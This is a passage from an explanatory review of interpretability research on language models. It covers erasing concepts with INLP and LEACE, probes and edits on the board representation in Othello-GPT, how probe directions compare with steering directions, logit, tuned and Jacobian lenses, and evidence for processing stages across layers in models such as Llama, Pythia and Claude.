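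INLP can also remove too little. It stops when linear probes can no longer decode the feature, but the later layers are nonlinear and may still extract it. The network could therefore be using the feature even if the effect is small. The projected vectors may also be unlike any the network processed in training, which alone could make its predictions worse. The random control matches the number of directions removed, but not how much the removal changes the vectors.

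In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) developed a method that makes a much smaller change. They proved that linear probes trained in the usual way can learn nothing about a feature if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the feature. In the noun and verb example, a second probe still works because the first projection leaves the averages different, at (1.6, −1.2) for nouns and (0.4, −0.3) for verbs.

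LEACE makes the averages equal in one step and, among all methods that add a constant to a linear transformation, changes the vectors least on average. For a feature with two values, its formula simplifies to

h_new = h − [v·(h − μ) / v·m] m, with v = Σ⁻¹m.

Here m is the difference between the two groups' averages, μ is the average of all the vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. LEACE uses v to measure how far a vector lies towards one group, then moves the vector back along m. In the example, v points along the first probe's weights, (0.6, 0.8), and m points along (2, 1). "Dog" and "sing" both move to (0, 0), and "city" and "eat" both move to (2, −1.5). No probe can now separate the nouns from the verbs, but the vectors still vary along one dimension.

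When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left part of speech slightly decodable. With LEACE, word prediction changed only mildly until layer 8, and the largest drop was at layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect was at layer 6, so much of that effect probably came from other information INLP had removed.

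Small edits also let researchers remove a feature from every layer, so that later layers can't simply restore it in linear form. Belrose and colleagues did this with part of speech in seven language models. The table shows the prediction error for three of these models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed | Word frequency alone |
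|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The large increases are good evidence that these models rely on the directions that encode part of speech. But after the edit, Pythia 12B did worse than a method that uses only how common each word is. Losing part of speech alone should not make a language model that bad, so the edited vectors probably disrupted other calculations as well.

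LEACE also leaves nonlinear traces, and its guarantee doesn't rule out every linear one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when two classes have equal averages, a linear score can still be informative if it is judged by how well it ranks pairs of examples. Suppose four nouns score 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction and four verbs all score 0. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from this score, but a cut-off at 0.5 would classify seven of the eight words correctly.

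### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

If a network's predictions get worse after an experimenter removes a feature, other damage to the activations could be the cause. Changing the feature from one value to another is a more specific test because the experimenter can predict the new output.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and learned from 20 million random games. It received only the sequence of moves, such as "C5", with no information about the board or the rules. Of its top predictions, 0.01 per cent were illegal. This rose only to 0.02 per cent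 when training left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25 per cent on the untrained network.

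They then changed the colour of one disc in the network's activations but not in the sequence of moves. Starting from a chosen layer, they adjusted the activation vector at the last move in small steps,

h_new = h − α × (gradient of the probe's error on the edited board),

until the nonlinear probe reported the new colour. They repeated this at every later layer, because attention would otherwise bring back information about the original board.

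For example, if a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, black can play on the empty square. If the edit turns the white disc black, black has nothing to trap in that row, so the network should stop predicting the move unless another line makes it legal. The researchers compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting missing legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

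These results are strong evidence that the network uses the board representation to choose legal moves. Random damage would not produce the right moves for a different board, and the network could not have memorised a game that reaches an impossible board.

### Why the linear probe failed

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can decode the board from Othello-GPT when discs are labelled "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) and "yours" (belonging to the opponent). Earlier linear probes used the labels "black" and "white", and their failure had suggested that the network represents the board nonlinearly. The table gives probe accuracy on the same network at three of the stages they tested.

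| Probe and labels | First stage | Fourth stage | Seventh stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The relabelling helps because colour depends on two things at once. Let s be 1 for one of my discs and −1 for one of yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

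colour = s × t.

If the network stores s and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read either one but can't multiply them. It can identify empty squares, but it would get the colour of the others right only about half the time. About 53 per cent of the squares are empty, so its accuracy would be roughly 53 + 47 / 2 = 76 per cent, close to the 75 per cent it achieved. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply s and t, which is why it succeeded with the original labels.

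A failed linear probe therefore shows only that the feature, as the experimenter defined it, is not linearly decodable. The network may represent a closely related feature that makes the same information easy to use. In Othello, "mine" and "yours" are more natural categories than "black" and "white", since the rules are the same for both colours. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network.

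Trying different labels until a probe succeeds could also mislead, so they tested the new directions by intervention. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square at each layer. This averaged 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the 0.12 with gradient-based edits. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc averaged 0.02 errors.

The network probably doesn't rely only on its representation of the whole board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes predicted all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could decode the whole board. But editing the decoded board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms, some of which need only part of the board.

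### Steering current models with probe directions

Steering means adding a direction to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers often take the direction from a probe, as in the Othello experiments, but the best direction for detecting a feature may not be the best one for changing it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas showed with their two recording channels that a probe can give weight to a channel only because it helps cancel noise. Steering along that channel would then change something other than the feature.

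Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested a range of directions,

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ m,

scaled to length 1. Here m is again the difference between the two groups' averages, Σ_W describes the variation within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w avoids directions in which examples of the same group vary a lot, as a good probe should. When λ is very large, w points along m. In the noun and verb example, w would turn from (0.6, 0.8) towards (2, 1) as λ grows.

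A strong push along a direction may have a large effect just because it disrupts the whole model. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They tested truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, using positive and negative reviews.

In all six combinations of model and feature, the best direction for steering was closer to m than the best direction for probing was. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for m. But for truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21 to 64 per cent of m's effect on the model's preference for true answers. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as m, and a direction between the two had 27 to 56 per cent more effect. The in-between direction's advantage shrank or disappeared when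 probing and steering used matching texts.

When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths, the order of the two optima held in 59 of 60 combinations. They calculated all the directions from averages and covariances, so the results may not apply exactly to probes trained step by step. They also cite a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues, in which a trained probe and the difference between averages detected concepts equally well but had different effects as interventions. If a probe direction fails to steer a model, the model may still use the feature, since another direction may change the feature more effectively.

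Successful steering also needs to be compared with the effect of a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models towards "unknown", using the average difference between factual questions for which they had found no correct answer and those for which they had. Among wrong answers that a model rarely repeated when asked again, the share that became "I don't know" rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Among wrong answers that it usually repeated, the share rose by only 2 to 5 points. A random direction with the same side effect raised the share among the rarely repeated answers by 7, 9 and 1 points, and a stronger random push raised it further. Unstable answers may therefore change under almost any push, so only the effect beyond that of a random direction is evidence that the model responds to the feature itself.

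## Processing stages in current large language models

Unlike BERT, current large language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. At each position, the first layers process a token the model has already received, and the last layers predict the token that follows. Their stages could therefore differ considerably from BERT's progression from grammar to meaning. Researchers have proposed between two and four stages, and they disagree about what the second half of the network contributes.

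### The residual stream

Researchers use the name residual stream for the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its result. Each layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which processes each position separately. In symbols,

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + a_ℓ + m_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the residual stream before layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the output of attention and m_ℓ is the output of the MLP. The final vector is the token's starting vector plus the additions of all the layers.

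Because the layers only add to the stream, an experimenter can delete one by leaving out its two additions. If 24 layers add vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, removing one vector leaves a sum whose cosine similarity with the original is √(23/24), or about 0.98. With 48 layers it would be about 0.99, so the direct effect of deleting a layer shrinks as networks get deeper. The indirect effect can be much larger, because every later layer then receives a different input.

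### The logit lens

To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The logit lens from the arithmetic experiments, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step at an earlier layer:

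p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. Unlike a probe, the lens can't learn the task itself, but it can only detect information that is already in the format of the output.

For example, a model might have two units and two words, where the score for "cat" is the first unit's activation and the score for "dog" is the second's. At layer 1 the residual stream is (2, 1), and the logit lens gives "cat" a probability of 73 per cent. Layer 2 adds (−1, 1), so the stream becomes (1, 2) and "dog" now has 73 per cent.

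If layer 2 swaps the two units for every input, then (2, 1) already determined the answer "dog" in a different format, and the prediction only seemed to change because the logit lens decoded (2, 1) incorrectly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports this kind of format change between layers and finds that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Its alternative, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final output. The resulting predictions tend to move smoothly closer to that output with each layer.

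### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how much each layer and its position matter. They used four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion), with between 12 and 48 layers. They deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining, and compared the models' predictions on a million tokens of text.

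Language models with a layer deleted or two layers swapped kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer, however, made the predictions nearly useless. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

Lad and colleagues suggest that the additive structure lets training build many short, partly redundant paths through the network. GPT-2 may be more robust than Pythia because its training switched off random units, or because each of its layers contains fewer parameters.

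However, even a 5 per cent loss from deleting one layer could become severe if an experimenter deleted several. Many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so a high average can hide failures on harder ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that earlier studies consistently found mathematics to be much more sensitive to layer deletion.

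### The evidence for four stages

Based on these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models process a token in four stages. They also examined models from Microsoft's Phi family.

| Stage | Approximate position | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Rest of the first half | Build up features of the token in its context |
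| Prediction ensembling | Most of the second half | Turn these features into candidates for the next token |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features that would add noise to the prediction |

The main evidence for detokenization is that attention heads in early layers attend more to the previous five tokens than heads in later layers do. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier parts of a four-token word to its last token. The damage from deleting the first layer is less specific evidence, because the deletion gives every later layer unfamiliar input. Csordás and colleagues add that less attention to the previous five tokens could mean that later heads attend to tokens further back or spread their attention more widely.

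The case for feature engineering rests largely on other studies. Probes for places and dates, for instance, improve most in the first half of a network, and steering a model's sentiment or its treatment of true statements works best around the same depth. Over these layers, the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction. Lad and colleagues measured this progress with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

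KL = Σ p log₂(p / p_ℓ),

where p is the final probability of each token and p_ℓ is its probability at layer ℓ. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and 0.67 bits between the two layers in the cat and dog example.

The KL divergence starts to fall faster around the middle of the network, and Lad and colleagues take this as the start of prediction ensembling. But the logit lens may cause part of this change. If the early layers hold predictions in another format, the divergence will stay high until a later layer converts them. The smoother fall under the tuned lens supports this possibility.

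A second measure avoids the problem by examining the weights directly. Lad and colleagues multiplied each MLP unit's output weights by W_U to find which tokens the unit makes more or less likely. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85 per cent of its depth. Their density differs greatly between model families. It is five to eight times higher in Phi models than in GPT-2, and prediction neurons make up nearly 15 per cent of some Phi layers.

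To test whether such units work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "-ing". Probes on groups of up to 32 units did better than probes on single units, and some did better than the model itself. This is only weak evidence that the network combines the units like votes, because a probe with more inputs will usually do better, and the model predicts from its whole vocabulary while the probe has only two options.

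Near the end of the network, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the MLPs make their largest additions to the residual stream. This fits the idea that the last layers remove unwanted candidates. But in some Pythia models the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, rises in the final layers, so "sharpening" does not describe those layers well.

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and say that several stages can occur at once. All their measures are averages over many tokens, so the model may process a particular name or number differently.

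### Why middle layers often give the best features

If the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, an earlier layer should be more useful for other purposes. Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested this in *Layer by Layer* (2025) with 32 text tasks, including classification, clustering and ranking search results. They used each layer's activation vectors in turn as the input. The models included BERT, Pythia, Llama 3 and Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent mechanism instead of attention.

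In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final layer. The average improvement was between 2 and 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Skean and colleagues explain this by compression, which they measure with an entropy. For all the tokens in a text, let p_i be the share of the activation vectors' total squared length that lies along direction i. The entropy is

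S = −Σ p_i log p_i.

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 2 bits when four directions have equal shares. If one direction has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, and the vectors lie almost on a line.

In Pythia, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, and the drop was larger in bigger models and grew during training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. Similarly, among image transformers, entropy dropped and accuracy peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, while accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four models trained with labels or by other methods. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting the next element causes this compression, and that the middle layers do well because they discard noise while keeping useful information.

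The first conclusion fits these models, but the second is less certain. Mamba's middle layers also did better than its last layer, although its entropy changed much less with depth. Middle layers therefore do not need compression to do better, and specialisation of the last layers could explain the difference even if compression does not help.

A single unit with very large activations may also cause low entropy. Suppose one unit has an activation of 100 for every token and 99 others have activations around 1. The first unit accounts for 99 per cent of the squared length, so the entropy is very low, even though the other units may distinguish all the tokens.

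*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found such outliers in real models. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few directions accounted for most of the variance in the middle layers, and this coincided with unusually large activations. The largest reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2, also trained to predict the next token, compressed their vectors gradually, with no sharp drop in the middle. This conflicts with the idea that next-token training always produces the drop, although the two studies measured compression differently.

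### Word identity and inflection

Li and Subramani also tested whether the layers separate a word's identity from its grammatical form. "Walk" and "walked" share a lexeme, the word regardless of its ending, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection, the past tense. They trained linear probes and probes with 64 hidden units on every layer of 25 models, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used texts in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

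In the early layers of the English models, linear probes identified the lexeme with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell with depth. The decline was steepest in BERT and a related model, and smallest in the generative models with more than 5 billion parameters. Averaged over models, accuracy fell from 95 to 25 per cent in Turkish, but was still 60 to 80 per cent in the later layers in Russian and Chinese. At all depths, probes identified inflection with around 90 per cent accuracy or higher in most languages, and 80 to 90 per cent in Turkish.

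It makes sense for information about the lexeme to fade in a model that has to replace the current token with the next one. But the probe had to choose among far more lexemes than inflections, and it made most of its errors on rare words. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the difficulty of the task could explain part of the difference.

They also measured selectivity, the gap in probe accuracy between real and arbitrary labels. It was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and near zero for lexemes. They interpret the lexeme result as a sign that lexeme probes rely on surface correlations, but the similarity of the real and control tasks may explain it more simply. The control task gives each word form its own random label, and a word form usually determines its lexeme, so both tasks consist largely of memorising one label per form. We would then expect near-zero selectivity even if the layer represented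 the lexeme well.

A probe can decode a word's inflection from every layer, so inflection does not mark a processing stage. Li and Subramani could also shift activation vectors from one inflection to another by adding the difference between the average vectors for the two. But they judged success by their probe's output rather than by the text the model produced, so this doesn't establish that the models use inflection at any particular depth.

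### Whether extra depth brings new computation

Deeper models generally perform better. The extra layers could build on earlier results or divide the same work into smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues studied this question mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school math questions.

They first compared the length of each layer's addition to the residual stream with the length of the stream itself. The ratio stayed fairly constant in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The stream gets longer as layers add to it, so the ratio would fall even if every addition had the same length, but that fall would be gradual.

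The direction of the additions changed at the same point. In much of the first half, they had a negative cosine similarity with the stream, which suggests that the layers were erasing information. In the second half, the similarity was mostly positive, so the layers were strengthening what was already there.

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers but affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier positions, predictions at later positions hardly changed, except when the skipped layer was one of some layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half refines the current prediction instead of computing results for later use.

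If a model builds up an answer step by step, harder problems should need more layers. The researchers tested this with a depth score. Like BERT's centre of gravity, the score is an average layer number, but each layer is weighted by how much skipping it affects later positions. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. However, the test could have missed a modest change, because there were only 20 examples at each level and an average doesn't show how widely the effects spread.

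In the final test, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activation vector from the smaller one's. Predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, so they interpret the larger model as a stretched version of the smaller one. However, the prediction error covers the whole vector, so a new computation that adds only a small component would barely affect it, even if the model's answer depended on that component.

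Not all transformers have this fixed depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was clearer in a design that reuses the same weights in several layers.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters also underuse their depth. This was true of the original models, versions trained to follow instructions, and versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The study relies partly on the logit lens and cosine similarities in the residual stream, and it calls for better-validated measures.

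### Three bands of layers in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do tie functions to bands of layers. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream affects the final vector at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J_ℓ, and the lens is

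p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged. In the cat and dog example, J_ℓ would swap the two units, so the Jacobian lens would correctly decode "dog" at layer 1.

Gurnee and colleagues call the three bands "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". In roughly the first third of the model, the lens mostly gives meaningless words. Between about 38 and 92 per cent of the depth, it gives concepts that often persist over several positions, and in the last layers it gives the next token. When Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens gave "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next piece of the sentence.

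The boundaries come largely from statistics of the lens, so the early band could look empty because the lens doesn't work there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They replaced a country's starting vector with a mixture of the vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation vector moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38 per cent of the depth, it switched abruptly when the proportions crossed a threshold. This supports a real change near the first boundary, but only for single-token country names.

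Ablation gives stronger evidence of what the middle band does. At each position, the researchers removed the ten directions that the lens ranked highest. Doing this over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy to near zero on 50 questions that require combining facts, but barely affected the model's ability to judge sentiment or answer multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

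These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models do not build on intermediate results. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, the logit lens also showed intermediate results of arithmetic only in the second half of the network. Claude may build on intermediate results more than Llama 3.1 does. The methods also differ. Deleting a whole layer may have little effect if neighbouring layers carry the same information, whereas Gurnee and colleagues removed the information from many layers at once. Applying both interventions to the same model and questions would help show whether the difference comes from the models or the methods.

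Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are not public. They can apply the lens to open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on one, but such an example doesn't test whether the three bands occur there.

### Findings by relative depth

In this table, 0 per cent is the start of the network and 100 per cent is its output. The positions are approximate and come from different models.

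| Relative depth | What researchers measured | Method | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Predictions become nearly useless without it (Lad and colleagues) | Deletion and swapping | None among these studies |
| 0–38% | Few meaningful words in the readout (Gurnee and colleagues) | Jacobian lens | Probes decode word identity and inflection here (Li and Subramani) |
| Highest early, then falling | Word identity (Li and Subramani) | Linear probes | Task difficulty may explain part of the fall |
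| All depths | Inflection (Li and Subramani) | Linear probes | None, but it doesn't mark a stage |
| Around 50% | Best features for text tasks (Skean and colleagues) | Scoring each layer on 32 tasks | Compression or specialised last layers could explain it |
| Around 50% | Compressed activation vectors (Skean and colleagues) | Entropy | Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2 show no sharp drop (Li and Subramani) |
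| From about 50% | Predictions approach the final output (Lad, Csordás and their colleagues) | Logit lens | Progress is smoother with the tuned lens |
| 50–100% | Little effect on later positions (Csordás and colleagues) | Skipping layers | Claude uses concepts held between 38 and 92% to combine facts (Gurnee and colleagues) |
| Around 85% | Most prediction neurons (Lad and colleagues) | Output weights | Density varies several-fold between model families |
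| Last layers | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons (Lad and colleagues) | Output weights | Predictions become less certain in some Pythia models, not sharper |
| 92–100% | The readout switches to the next token (Gurnee and colleagues) | Jacobian lens | The logit lens places the start of this change near 50% in other models |
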